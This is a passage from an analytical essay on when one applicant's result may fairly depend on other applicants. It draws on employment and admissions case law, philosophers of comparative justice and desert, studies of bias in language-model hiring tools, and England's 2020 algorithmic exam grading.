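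The opinion did not change the statute. SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* quotes employment lawyer Christopher Patrick, who points out that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims and that the Guidelines remained codified. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which regulates federal civil service hiring, has since removed references to the Guidelines from its own rules. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* says that the change took effect on 31 July and has limited practical impact on private employers. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC put rescission of the Guidelines on its regulatory agenda, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rescission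 by early December 2026.

The federal government also ranks its own applicants. Its managers long had to choose from the top three names on a list, but Congress abolished this "rule of three". According to OPM (2025), agencies may now consider more applicants from the top of the list, but not fewer than three. They can set the limit by a cut-off score, a fixed number of people or a percentage of the top applicants. These methods differ in how the other applicants affect who is considered. Under a 10 percent rule, for example, an applicant ranked eighth out of 80 would be considered, but if 20 people ranked below her withdrew, she would not be, because only the top six would qualify.

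### Adjusting scores by group

In the 1980s many state employment offices gave jobseekers a federal aptitude test and reported the results to employers as percentiles. They calculated the percentiles separately for Black applicants, Hispanic applicants, and everyone else, so an employer could receive quite different percentiles for two people who gave identical answers.

In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress banned employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Like *Manhart* on pensions, the ban keeps certain group memberships out of the calculation. An employer may still report and use an applicant's percentile among all applicants, but not her percentile among applicants of her own race.

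Designers of hiring software could break this rule while trying to be fair. Suppose an employer finds that its model gives one racial group lower scores for equally good résumés, and lowers the pass mark for that group to compensate. If a court treated the model's score as the result of an employment-related test, the correction would probably be illegal, however accurate it was. Changing the model or the prompt so that equally good résumés get equal scores would be safer.

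Courts have allowed some practices that look similar. Chicago grouped close scores on a fire department promotion exam into bands and treated everyone in a band as having the same score. In 2001 the Seventh Circuit upheld this, and Judge Posner compared it to a school's switch from number grades to letter grades. He added that banding adopted to make Black candidates' scores look higher would be forbidden. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the Fourth Circuit held that the FBI may set different fitness standards for men and women if the standards are equally demanding for each sex. Jay Bauer did 29 push-ups, but men needed 30 and women 14. The court took physical differences between the sexes into account, which is hard to reconcile with the plain words of the 1991 ban.

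### When the better-qualified applicant loses

If two people meet the standard for one post, threshold selection doesn't settle who gets it. Some rules allow the choice to depend on another fact about one of them, such as a disability or her sex. The legal dispute is over whether the other person's better qualifications must count first.

American courts disagree about whether an employer must reassign a disabled employee to a vacant job when someone better qualified applies. Pam Huber filled orders in a Wal-Mart warehouse for $13 an hour until she injured her arm. She asked for a vacant clerical job, but Wal-Mart gave it to someone better qualified, and she ended up as a janitor at less than half her former pay. The Eighth Circuit ruled for Wal-Mart. The Supreme Court agreed to hear her appeal, but the parties settled first.

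In *EEOC v. St. Joseph's Hospital* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit also held that the ADA does not require reassignment without competition. Leokadia Bryk, a nurse on a psychiatric ward, needed a cane, and the hospital feared that a patient might use it as a weapon. It gave her 30 days to compete with other applicants for another post, and she did not get one. The court thought that passing over better candidates was a poor way to run a business, especially a hospital, where lives are at stake.

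The Seventh Circuit's contrary view in *EEOC v. United Airlines* rests on the wording of the Act, which lists "reassignment to a vacant position" among the possible accommodations. A mere chance to compete for the vacancy would give an employee very little, because she could have applied for it anyway. The reply is that the Act provides only that accommodation "may include" reassignment, so a particular reassignment may still be unreasonable. The courts disagree about whether an accommodation can override a merit policy.

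Facts about other employees can matter even under *United Airlines*. The Supreme Court had held in *US Airways v. Barnett* (2002) that an employer ordinarily need not violate a seniority system to reassign a disabled worker. A colleague's seniority can therefore block a reassignment, although better qualifications ordinarily cannot. This is because employees have settled expectations under a seniority system, whereas a policy of hiring the best applicant doesn't guarantee anyone a particular job.

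The European Court of Justice has mostly allowed an applicant's sex to count only when the candidates are otherwise about equal. In 1995 it rejected a rule in Bremen that gave equally qualified women automatic priority. Hellmut Marschall, a German teacher, then challenged a similar law in North Rhine-Westphalia after the authorities planned to promote an equally qualified woman instead of him. That law gave women priority in grades where they were outnumbered, unless reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. In *Marschall* (1997) the court accepted the law because this exception guaranteed each man an objective assessment of everything relevant to his own case.

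*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a professorship at the University of Gothenburg. A Swedish regulation required the university to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified rival, unless the gap in qualifications was so large that the appointment would no longer be objective. The selection board's first choice, a woman, withdrew. The university then appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist over Leif Anderson, although most of the board thought him considerably better qualified. The court held that EU law did not permit the regulation. It would have accepted a preference between candidates whose merits were equal or nearly equal.

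In both cases, the number of men and women already in the grade and the gap between the two candidates could matter. The cases differed in how large a gap sex could outweigh. Whether candidates count as "nearly equal" also depends on how precisely they are assessed. A panel that reports scores out of 100 will find fewer ties than one that uses five grades, even if it learns nothing more about the candidates.

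Britain's Equality Act 2010 lets an employer prefer an applicant from a disadvantaged or under-represented group if the applicant is "as qualified as" the other person and the preference is proportionate. Matthew Furness, a white heterosexual man, passed every stage of recruitment at Cheshire Police, an English force, in 2017 and 2018 but did not get a place. The force had treated all 127 people who passed the interview as equally qualified and given priority to those from under-represented groups.

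In *Furness v. Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019), an employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against Furness because of his race, sex and sexual orientation. The force had treated everyone who met the pass mark as tied, then used the tie-break on almost all of them. The tribunal did not believe that 127 candidates could all be equally good. The first-instance decision does not bind other tribunals, but its reasoning seems right on the Act's wording, because people who meet the same minimum are not necessarily equally qualified.

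The ruling doesn't require employers to act on every difference in score. Chicago justified its bands by claiming that small differences meant nothing, and Cheshire could have tried to show the same. But it wouldn't help an employer to say that its model gave everyone nearly the same score, because bunched scores like those in *You're Hired* may result from how the model scores rather than from similarity among the applicants.

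To see how these rules differ, suppose A and C apply for one post with a pass mark of 70. A scored 82, while C scored 74 and belongs to the group that the rule favours.

| Rule | Who gets the post | Fact about A that can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reassignment, Seventh Circuit | C | seniority, or undue hardship from passing A over |
| Reassignment, Eleventh Circuit | A | none needed; A is better qualified |
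| Tie-break in *Marschall* | A | C could win only if their merits were equal and nothing else favoured A |
| Swedish regulation rejected in *Abrahamsson* | probably C | a very large lead over C |
| Cheshire's practice, found unlawful | C | nothing about A's merits; only A's belonging to an under-represented group too |

### Individual consideration in university admissions

For 45 years the U.S. Supreme Court let universities consider an applicant's race as long as they also considered the applicant as an individual. The Court partly meant that each applicant had a right to be compared with the others.

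The University of California, Davis, medical school reserved 16 of its 100 places for disadvantaged members of minority groups. It twice rejected Allan Bakke, a white applicant. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), Justice Powell, whose opinion controlled the result, objected that white applicants could compete for only 84 places, while minority applicants could compete for all 100. He wrote that a university could count race as a "plus" in an applicant's file if this did not "insulate the individual from comparison with all other candidates for the available seats".

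Powell also allowed the university to consider who else it was admitting. He attached a description of Harvard's system, which gives the example of a committee with a few places left choosing between two Black applicants. One is a successful doctor's child with strong academic promise. The other grew up in a poor neighbourhood and has had less academic success but has shown energy and leadership. The committee might prefer whichever kind of student it had admitted fewer of. A white applicant with extraordinary artistic talent might have an edge over both. On this view, a university can consider applicants individually even though each one's value to the class depends on who else is in it.

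In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the University of Michigan's undergraduate college gave every applicant from an under-represented minority 20 of the 100 points that normally guaranteed admission. The Supreme Court struck this down because the points were automatic. The majority noted that an applicant whose artistic talent rivaled Picasso's could earn at most five points for it. The university argued that it had too many applications to consider each one individually, but the Court replied that administrative difficulty could not justify an unconstitutional system. Language models weaken the university's argument further because they can read every essay, though they may not give each one proper weight.

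Michigan's law school won on the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003). It chose around 350 students from more than 3,500 applicants by reading whole files, and it gave no fixed number of points for race. It sought a "critical mass" of minority students, enough that they would not feel isolated, and its staff tracked the make-up of the class through daily reports. A majority of five accepted both practices. Justice Kennedy argued in dissent that the daily reports could turn the last stage of selection into racial balancing. If he was right, a late applicant might face a different standard from an early one because of the students admitted in between.

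The Court in effect ended this line of cases in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). In the final stage of Harvard's process, called the "lop", the committee cut down a provisional list by looking only at each applicant's race and whether the applicant was an alumnus's child, a recruited athlete, or eligible for financial aid. Harvard said that it never counted race against an applicant. Chief Justice Roberts answered that admissions are zero-sum, so favoring some applicants because of race disadvantages others because of race. An applicant may still write about how race has affected her life, and the university may credit the courage or determination this shows, but it must treat her according to her experiences as an individual.

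The fact that admissions are zero-sum cannot justify the decision by itself, because preferences for athletes also take places from other applicants and the Court did not forbid them. The decision also depends on the premise that a university may not put anyone at a disadvantage because of race. Universities may therefore still compare applicants and build a varied class, but they may no longer choose one applicant over another because of the racial make-up of the class. HR Dive (2026) notes that the ruling applied to higher education, though employment lawyers expected it to make employers more cautious too.

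The law is less clear on how far a school may pursue racial diversity by race-neutral means. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam and set aside places for the top 1.5 percent of pupils at each local middle school. The Fourth Circuit upheld the plan in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review it the next year. The Office of Legal Counsel cites Justice Alito's dissent from that refusal to support its view that a neutral rule is discriminatory if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Under the plan, whether a pupil gets one of these places depends on how well her classmates are doing, so a pupil who misses out might have had a place with the same record at another middle school.

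## Whether fairness to a person is a matter of comparison

A pupil who misses a place at Thomas Jefferson High School because her classmates did better can complain only about the comparison if the school recorded her own marks correctly. If the school had mixed up her file with someone else's, her complaint would have nothing to do with her classmates. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg separated these two kinds of complaint in "Noncomparative Justice" (1974), and his distinction helps show which of C's complaints are legitimate.

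### Verdicts and shares

Justice is noncomparative when what a person is due depends only on facts about her, and comparative when it also depends on what other people are due or what they get. A court that convicts an innocent man wrongs him, and we can see this without looking at other trials. If the court convicted every other innocent defendant as well, it would treat them all alike but wrong more people. By contrast, nobody can say whether a child's slice of cake is unfairly small without knowing how many children there are and how much the others got.

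Comparative and noncomparative justice can conflict. Suppose a police officer stops eleven speeding drivers and fines only the one with a beard. The fine is no more than his speeding deserves, so he has no noncomparative complaint, but he has a strong comparative one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* connects justice with treating relevantly similar cases in the same way. A court can do this without comparing defendants, by giving each one exactly what the law prescribes.

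Decisions about jobs, grades, loans and housing can go wrong in both ways.

| Decision | Wrong whoever else applies | Wrong only beside other people |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring score | the model overlooks a qualification | the employer interviews a weaker applicant in her place |
| Grade | the examiner marks a correct answer wrong | the examiner gives only some pupils extra time |
| Loan | the bank records someone else's default against her | a fund with a fixed budget lends to a riskier applicant instead |
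| Place in a housing queue | the council leaves a child off her record | the council puts a family in less need ahead of her |

A score or a grade is mainly a judgment about one person, and Feinberg counted the grading of merit as noncomparative. A loan decision is usually noncomparative too, because a bank with enough money can lend to everyone likely to repay. The bank uses other borrowers' records as evidence of how likely an applicant is to repay, but she is not competing with those borrowers. A place in a housing queue is comparative by definition, since being fourth means that three households are ahead, even though the applicant's place depends on facts about her own need.

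C's fall from 74 to 68 is therefore a noncomparative wrong, even though a comparison caused it. If the batch had lowered all five scores by six points, the ranking would be unchanged and nobody could complain of being treated worse than a rival. But C would still have lost the interview that the employer promised to everyone who reached 70.

### Treating someone as an individual

C might also say that the employer failed to treat her as an individual. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's "We Are All Different" (2011) defines treating someone as an individual as treating her in light of all relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. Eidelson's "Treating People as Individuals" (2013) links the duty to autonomy, a person's capacity to shape her own life. Beeghly's "Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals" (2018) quotes Eidelson's two conditions for meeting it. Someone judging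 a person must give reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of how she has exercised her autonomy, and if the judgment concerns her choices, it must not disparage her capacity to make them.

Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson both allow statistical generalization, but they disagree about what an employer must add to the statistics, and why. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, discuss an admissions officer, Parker, who discards Muhammad's application because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, Parker fails to treat Muhammad as an individual because he ignores better evidence, such as the CV in front of him. On Eidelson's account, he fails because the evidence he ignores shows what Muhammad has made of his life. The accounts differ when the neglected evidence has nothing to do with anyone's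 choices. An employer who ignores the result of an applicant's colour-vision test, and guesses from the average for men, has failed to treat him as an individual in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense but has only been careless in Eidelson's.

Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen turns a particular way of wronging people into a general duty to be careful with evidence. Beeghly adds that requiring people to use only "reasonably available" information excuses too much. She imagines a man from a closed sect who sees gay protesters from a bus and thinks of them as paedophiles. He may have used all the information he could reasonably get, but he has still wronged them. An employer could exploit the same wording by arguing that a separate prompt for each applicant costs too much. Munch and Knudsen point out a difficulty with Eidelson's own account, which is that locking someone up without cause disregards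 his autonomy but does not obviously disregard his individuality.

In a later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson distinguishes respecting people's individuality from treating them as individuals in a "thin" sense, which means only deciding case by case and in detail. A town treats dogs as individuals in this thin sense if it tests each one for aggression instead of banning certain breeds. An employer whose model reads every file treats applicants as individuals in at least this sense.

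Both accounts concern what an employer must consider about C, and neither stops it from comparing her with A. They differ a little on scoring résumés in a batch. If everything in C's résumé informed the score of 68, Lippert-Rasmussen's condition seems to be met, because it requires the use of relevant information but doesn't rule out irrelevant influences. Eidelson's condition might not be met, because it is hard to call the weight given to five years of C's work reasonable if they count for less when a stronger résumé is in the same prompt.

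### Claims and lotteries

The British philosopher John Broome holds that fairness is entirely comparative. He asked when fairness requires choosing people by chance in "Selecting people randomly" (1984) and developed his answer in "Fairness" (1990). Broome uses the word "claims" for reasons to give a person a good that are duties owed to that person. Other reasons, such as the benefit to everyone else, are not claims. In his view, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims require equal treatment.

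Suppose two patients have equal claims to a single dose of a medicine. Giving it to either one treats equal claims unequally. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that the only perfectly fair option on Broome's theory is to give it to neither. That would waste the dose, and Broome thinks that fairness must be weighed against the good the medicine would do. A lottery is a compromise. One patient still goes without, but both have the same chance, so the doctor treats their claims equally in one respect. A lottery is therefore less fair than withholding the dose but fairer than simply giving it to one of them.

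This conclusion is less strange given how narrowly Broome defines fairness. In Piller's account, claims require institutions to satisfy them and to do so proportionally, but only the second requirement concerns fairness. An employer that promises interviews to everyone who scores at least 70 and then interviews nobody has been perfectly fair in Broome's sense, but it has broken its promise to each of them. Feinberg would call that a noncomparative injustice. The dispute over whether fairness is comparative is therefore partly about which wrongs to call unfair.

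When claims differ in strength, Broome's theory suggests a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get better chances. This is hard to apply to scores. Suppose A, B, C and D compete for one place with scores of 82, 78, 74 and 71, and that these scores reflect the strength of their claims. Chances in proportion to the scores would be about 27, 26, 24 and 23 percent, which is close to an equal lottery. If only points above the pass mark of 70 count, the chances become 48, 32, 16 and 4 percent. The scores alone don't settle which calculation is right, because they don't show how much stronger A's claim is than D's.

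It is also unclear whether a higher score strengthens a claim. Broome gives needs, rights and debts of gratitude as examples of sources of claims, but he offers no complete list. If a café owner owes the job to nobody, fairness in his sense does not bear on who gets it.

### Whether the best qualified deserve the job

The political philosopher David Miller argues in "Deserving Jobs" (1992) and later work that the best-qualified applicant deserves the job. Carey's *Justice in Hiring* (2024) explains Miller's reasoning that people deserve pay that fits the value of their contribution, and that hiring by merit is more likely than other methods to achieve this. If this is right, an employer who passes over the best applicant wrongs that applicant, even if the person hired is competent.

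Carey replies that an employer may have a duty to match pay to contribution, but that another applicant's need to afford healthcare might outweigh it. Carey adds that an employer could hire someone less qualified and still match pay to contribution, by paying that person less and offering a rise if the work goes well. Miller's principle would then determine the pay but not who gets the job. Segall (2012), in *Should the best qualified be appointed?*, denies that the best qualified have any claim to the job. Carey reports Segall's point that the best-qualified person need not have worked hardest, so effort cannot explain the supposed claim.

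Jobs also differ from the things people most clearly deserve. Miller's short essay *In Defence of Desert* gives the examples of a Booker Prize for the best novel and Usain Bolt's gold medal for running 100 metres in 9.69 seconds. The book and the race were finished when the judges made their awards, but a new employee has not yet done any of the work. An employer who picks A over C is predicting that A will do the job better, and being likely to do something well is a weaker basis for desert than having done it. Miller can answer that the prediction matters because it makes deserved pay more likely later. But then A's claim to the job is only as strong as the prediction, and a lead of a few points on a model's score would be very weak support for it.

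### An argument from scarcity and relevance

These ideas suggest a rule for when one applicant's result may depend on the others. The argument for it has five premises:

1. A selection decision can include a judgment about a person, such as a score, and an allocation of some good, such as a job.
2. What is true of a person does not depend on who else the institution is judging, so its judgment of her should not vary with them.
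3. If there is enough of the good for everyone who meets the standard, giving it to her takes nothing from anyone else, so the other applicants provide no reason to refuse her.
4. If there is too little, people's claims conflict and the institution has to choose between them.
5. Only differences that bear on the purpose of the good, or on the strength of people's claims to it, can justify choosing one person over another.

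A person's result may fairly depend on other applicants only when what they are applying for is scarce, and then only on relevant differences between her and them.

Parts of this argument are very old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Hume's remark that nobody would have thought of justice in a world where everyone already had all they could want, and Aristotle's view that when there are too few flutes, the best players should get them. But scarcity and relevance are both harder to determine than the argument makes them seem.

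Suppose C is about to get the last place when F, who would score 90, applies a day after the deadline. F would do the work better, and applying a day late is weak evidence of how well she would do it. If only relevant differences may decide who gets the place, the employer should take F. But someone even better might apply next week, and by that reasoning C could never be sure of the place.

The employer can defend the deadline as a fair procedure. A coin toss is a fair way to decide which team kicks off, even though neither team has a claim to kick off. A published deadline applies to everyone and lets applicants get an answer, and Carey notes that people care when they get a job as well as whether they get one. The premise about relevance should therefore be limited to the choice among people in the pool, while an impartial rule announced in advance may settle who is in it. The case is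 a bigger problem for the view that the best qualified deserve the job. C was the best person for the last place only among those who had applied by the deadline, and it is odd that what she deserves should depend on when the deadline fell.

If A and B are equally good in every relevant way, no relevant difference can justify choosing one over the other. Taken literally, the argument would leave the post empty, which is also the outcome Broome calls perfectly fair. Few people would accept that. The obvious fix is to let chance decide between equally good candidates, provided each has an equal chance.

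The order of the files does not automatically meet that condition. If a system always sorts applicants by surname and its model favours whoever comes first, an applicant called Abbott will always have an advantage over an equally good applicant called Young. Shuffling the files would equalize their chances, but unlike a tie-break, the order effect could still let a weaker applicant beat a stronger one.

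**A team needs people with different skills.** An office has three applicants for two translator jobs. A and B, who scored 82 and 78, translate French, and C, who scored 74, translates Spanish. The office has work in both languages, so A and C make a better pair than A and B, even though B scored higher than C. If A hadn't applied and there were only one job, B might have beaten C. The employer therefore has a good reason to let the choice between B and C depend on whether A applied.

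The case is consistent with the premise that judgments should stay fixed. B is as good a translator as before, so her score should remain at 78, even though how much her French adds changes once the office has A. But the case does show that relevant differences need not be differences in how good people are individually. An employer who relies on this should be able to name the missing skill, and cannot justify lowering B's score by saying that teams need variety.

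Suppose an employer has one vacancy but enough money for two posts. C's rejection depends on A only because the employer chose to offer a single post. Employers regularly create and abolish posts, whereas nobody could have created a second usable frequency in Grand Rapids.

A scarcity that someone chose can sometimes justify comparing people. The salary for a second post could pay for better equipment or lower prices, so hiring C would often move the shortage elsewhere. But because the employer controls the number of posts, C can accept that A is better and still reasonably ask why there was only one, which a ranking doesn't explain. A council that holds back empty flats for no good reason owes the families in its queue an explanation of the shortage, even if it ranks their needs perfectly. The argument is more plausible if "scarce" means that meeting everyone's claim would leave someone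 else worse off.

### Relative merit and sufficient merit

Some people would deny that a judgment can stay fixed while the pool changes, because they think all merit is relative. To them, a fast typist is someone who types faster than most people, and a strong applicant is someone stronger than the other applicants. Miller describes a similar worry about pay, that nobody can say what a fair wage is without looking at what many other people do and earn.

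This shows that many standards come from comparisons, but the comparison need not be with the current pool. A girl who is tall for a ten-year-old is still tall for her age when a taller ten-year-old enters the room. An employer can base its pass mark on thousands of past applicants and then keep it fixed. Bolt's gold medal depended on the other runners, but his time would have been 9.69 seconds whoever else ran. A defender of relative merit might answer that interviewers have no stopwatch for judgment or leadership and can see such qualities only by comparing people. That may be a good reason to measure these qualities by comparison, but it doesn't show that a person's judgment or leadership changes with who else applies.

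Carey accepts that jobs are scarce but denies that being better qualified is a relevant difference among people who are all good enough. He argues from everyone's strong interest in meaningful work, which offers a chance to develop skills and contribute to society as well as pay. An employer may exclude people whose appointment would burden it unreasonably or endanger others. But a properly set threshold already takes the interests of the employer and those others into account, so the employer cannot appeal to them again to prefer one qualified person over another. When nothing else separates the candidates, the employer should usually draw lots. In the example of the five applicants, A, B, C and D would each have an even chance of one of the two places. If A withdrew, the others' chances would rise to two in three. C's chance would still depend on how many people qualified, but no longer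 on how well qualified they were.

Carey exempts jobs that need exceptional talent, such as lead designer at a fashion house, and work like heart surgery, where a small difference in skill might save lives. Employers across an industry would also have to follow the same rule, so that those who drew lots did not lose out to competitors that didn't.

The weak step seems to be the claim that the threshold fully accounts for the employer's interests. A threshold can balance the risk of hiring C against her interest in having a chance at all. Choosing between A and C is a different problem, because one of them will get the job either way. Hiring the better one doesn't make the applicants worse off as a group, and it may help the employer and its customers. To defend the lottery, Carey must also argue that A and C have equal claims to the job and so should have equal chances, which Miller denies.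 Neither side has a decisive argument, but Carey's view becomes stronger as differences in score become smaller and less reliable, because an employer that always prefers a 74 to a 71 isn't really hiring on merit if the model can't reliably distinguish them.

### When arbitrary decisions wrong anyone

Suppose a model's choice between C and D depends on something irrelevant, such as which file came first. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022) that arbitrary decisions usually don't wrong the people they affect. An employer who rejects C on a whim may be foolish, but C usually has no right to a good reason from that particular employer. Creel and Hellman allow for exceptions in special circumstances, and a promise to interview everyone who reaches 70 is plausibly such a circumstance.

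Creel and Hellman think scale matters because it changes how much a rejected person loses. If each employer is arbitrary in its own way, a person rejected by one can try another. If they all use the same algorithm, or several built from the same data, one arbitrary feature can shut her out of a large part of the job market. They think this wrongs her because it excludes her from so many important opportunities without a strong enough justification for that loss. Making the algorithm consistent would not help, since it might then reject her everywhere. As one remedy, they consider varying the decisions, for example by adding some randomness, so that the same people are not rejected every time.

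*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) offers some evidence on whether models would agree in this way. Bone and colleagues gave ten small open models a job vacancy and two artificial candidate profiles, and asked which candidate to call back. The vacancies covered 76 occupations. Each model judged each version of a pair 20 times, with the order of the profiles reversed in half the trials. The researchers counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate in fewer than half of the trials.

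Base models, which have learned only to continue text, excluded 5.6 percent of candidates in this sense. After further training to follow instructions, the models excluded 17.3 percent. The figure would have been about 1 percent if each model had chosen between the two profiles by coin toss, and about 50 percent if all ten had always agreed.

Much of this agreement may be justified. The further training made the models' choices depend more on how well candidates' skills and experience matched the job, and ten employers who all reject a poorly matched applicant are not being arbitrary. The models' treatment of age is harder to defend. When the researchers changed only the graduation date on a profile, the models excluded 20.1 percent of older candidates and 14.5 percent of younger ones. These figures do not show how many people would be unable to find work, because the experiment tested each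 candidate against the same single rival every time. In a real job market, someone who loses to a strong rival at one firm may face weaker competition at the next.

The same distinction applies to arbitrary features of a prompt. If C's score drops because of the résumés beside hers, another employer will probably compare her with different applicants, and her score may rise instead. But if most employers' software sorted applicants by surname, and their models showed the preference for the first-listed candidate that Vohra and Ravikiran found, applicants called Young would be at a disadvantage at one firm after another for a reason unrelated to their work.

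## Scores defined by the group when nothing is scarce

A first-aid course can certify everyone who learns CPR, so the argument from scarcity implies that no trainee's result should depend on the rest of the class. But many institutions grade people by their position in a group even when they could pass everyone, and some of their reasons are good.

### Level and position

In "Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes" (1963), the psychologist Robert Glaser distinguished norm-referenced scores, which give a person's position in a group, from criterion-referenced scores, which compare a person's performance with an absolute standard, such as carrying out all the steps of CPR correctly. One test can produce both, since a trainee who gets 18 of 20 steps right may also have done better than 60 percent of her class.

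Testers first wanted norm-referenced tests mainly for selecting students for educational programmes, according to Frederiksen and White in *Intelligent Tutors Intelligent Testers*, and the tests suited that job. They are less useful to a teacher, because knowing that a pupil is at the 40th percentile in arithmetic doesn't tell the teacher whether the pupil can do long division. Criterion-referenced tests were originally meant to describe what students know or have accomplished, as *Setting Standards* points out, although people often take "criterion" to mean a pass mark.

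Two norm-referenced scores are especially common. The percentile rank is the percentage of the group that scored lower, with ties (including the person herself) counting half:

percentile rank = 100 × (number lower + ½ × number equal) ÷ number in the group

The standardized score, or z-score, measures how far a mark is from the group's average:

z = (mark − average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the marks are. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the average.

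Suppose trainees A, B, C, D and E on the first-aid course score 82, 78, 74, 71 and 60 in the exam. C's mark is 74 in every row of this table.

| Group | Average | Standard deviation | C's percentile rank | C's z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 73 | 7.5 | 50 | +0.13 |
| F, who scores 90, takes E's place | 79 | 6.6 | 30 | −0.75 |
| E scores 40 instead of 60 | 69 | 15.0 | 50 | +0.33 |

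When F joins, C falls from the middle of the group to well below average, although she gave the same answers. C's percentile rank changes only if someone moves past her, joins or leaves, but her z-score can change whenever anyone's mark does. In the last row, E, who was already below C, gets a worse result, which improves C's z-score but leaves her percentile rank unchanged.

### Why anyone would want such a score

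Tests vary in difficulty. If this year's exam is so hard that everyone loses eight points, some people who would have passed last year will fall below a fixed pass mark of 70. Their z-scores will stay the same, because the average falls by eight points too.

Graders also vary in severity. If one examiner gives an average of 62 and another gives 70, standardizing each examiner's marks removes the difference. This is fair if both examiners received similar work, for instance because the papers were assigned at random. If the first examiner received weaker papers, standardizing penalizes the second examiner's students for doing better work.

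Levels can also be hard to define. Most people would agree on what counts as correct CPR, but not on how good an essay must be to earn a B. In *Standards and Criteria* (1978), Gene Glass reviewed six methods of setting standards for criterion-referenced tests and concluded that they were all arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. If he was right, one advantage of a percentile is that it can be calculated without defining a level.

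### England's exam grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had to find another way to grade A-levels, the exams most students take at 18 before university. It explained its method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

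In each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students. Ofqual wanted the rankings because research suggested that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades. The teachers' grades turned out to be generous, and would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using the grades unchanged would have penalized students whose teachers had been strict.

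Ofqual's solution was to predict how many of each grade a school should get in each subject, and then hand the grades out in rank order. Its report works through a school with 35 students:

1. Over the previous three years, 42.7 percent of the school's students had achieved at least a B in the subject.
2. Ofqual compared this year's class with those earlier classes, using the exams that students take at 16. National data suggested that 43.7 percent of students with this year's earlier results would get at least a B, compared with 38.3 percent for the earlier classes.
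3. Some students had no earlier results on file, so Ofqual scaled the difference down by the share it could match, 0.89. The prediction was therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5 percent.
4. Since 47.5 percent of 35 is 16.6, the students ranked 1 to 17 got at least a B and the student ranked 18 got a C. By the same calculation for the other grades, the top three got an A* and the student ranked last failed.
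5. Ofqual put students from all schools on one scale and set the final boundaries so that national results matched a national prediction. This could move students who were close to a boundary up or down.

In a class of this size, a teacher could affect a student's result only through the ranking. Her own exam results at 16 counted only as part of the class's record. If nobody at her school had got an A* in three years and this year's class looked no stronger than the earlier ones, the grades predicted for the school included no A*, so she could not get one however good her work was.

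The method also made classmates compete for grades, though Ofqual could have allowed any number of A*s. Some people worried that schools would rank private candidates, who study elsewhere and use a school mainly to enter the exam, below their own students, because a private candidate at the top of the list might take a grade from one of those students. Ofqual therefore left private candidates out of the calculation and afterwards gave each one a grade that fitted between those of her neighbours in the ranking. The other students still competed with one another.

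Small classes were an exception, because past results predict very little about a handful of students. Ofqual measured size with the harmonic mean of the number of students this year and the total number in the earlier years, which is low if either number is low. If the mean was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual blended the teachers' grades with its own prediction, and above 15 it used only the prediction. For example, a class of 6 at a school with 12 past students had a harmonic mean of 8, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 70 percent.

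As a result, a student's grade depended partly on how many others took her subject. In Latin, 72 percent of schools were small enough to use teachers' grades alone, and the share of A*s was 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, 9 percent of schools were that small, and the difference was 0.2 points.

Ofqual lowered about 281,000 of the teachers' grades, or 39.1 percent of 718,276 A-level entries. Most fell by one grade, but 3.5 percent fell by two or more. Only 2.2 percent rose. Cyndecka notes in *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR* that the downgrading affected state schools and students from the poorest backgrounds much more than private schools. Ofqual had found no evidence in its own analysis that the process introduced bias.

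Students received these results on 13 August, and Ofqual withdrew them after four days of protest. Its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) covers the final grades, which were the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. At least 37.7 percent of A-level entries therefore got an A or A*, compared with 27.6 percent under the calculation.

After the withdrawal, a student's grades still depended on other people, but they now depended on how generous the teacher had been rather than on classmates and former students. Students used these grades to compete for limited university places, so a student with a strict teacher could lose a place to one with a more generous teacher.

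### Norway and the International Baccalaureate

The International Baccalaureate (IB), which awards a school diploma recognized by universities worldwide, also cancelled its exams in 2020. It calculated students' grades from coursework marked by outside examiners, teachers' predictions and a "school context" factor. Cyndecka quotes the IB's explanation that it based this factor on "historical prediction data" and applied it equally to every student in a school who took the same subject at the same level. Thousands of students got much lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

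The IB did not say how it weighted the three parts. According to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*, the IB declined to publish the model, denied that it was an algorithm, and pointed out that average scores were in line with earlier years. Stable averages are a weak defence, because an average can stay the same while many individual grades are wrong.

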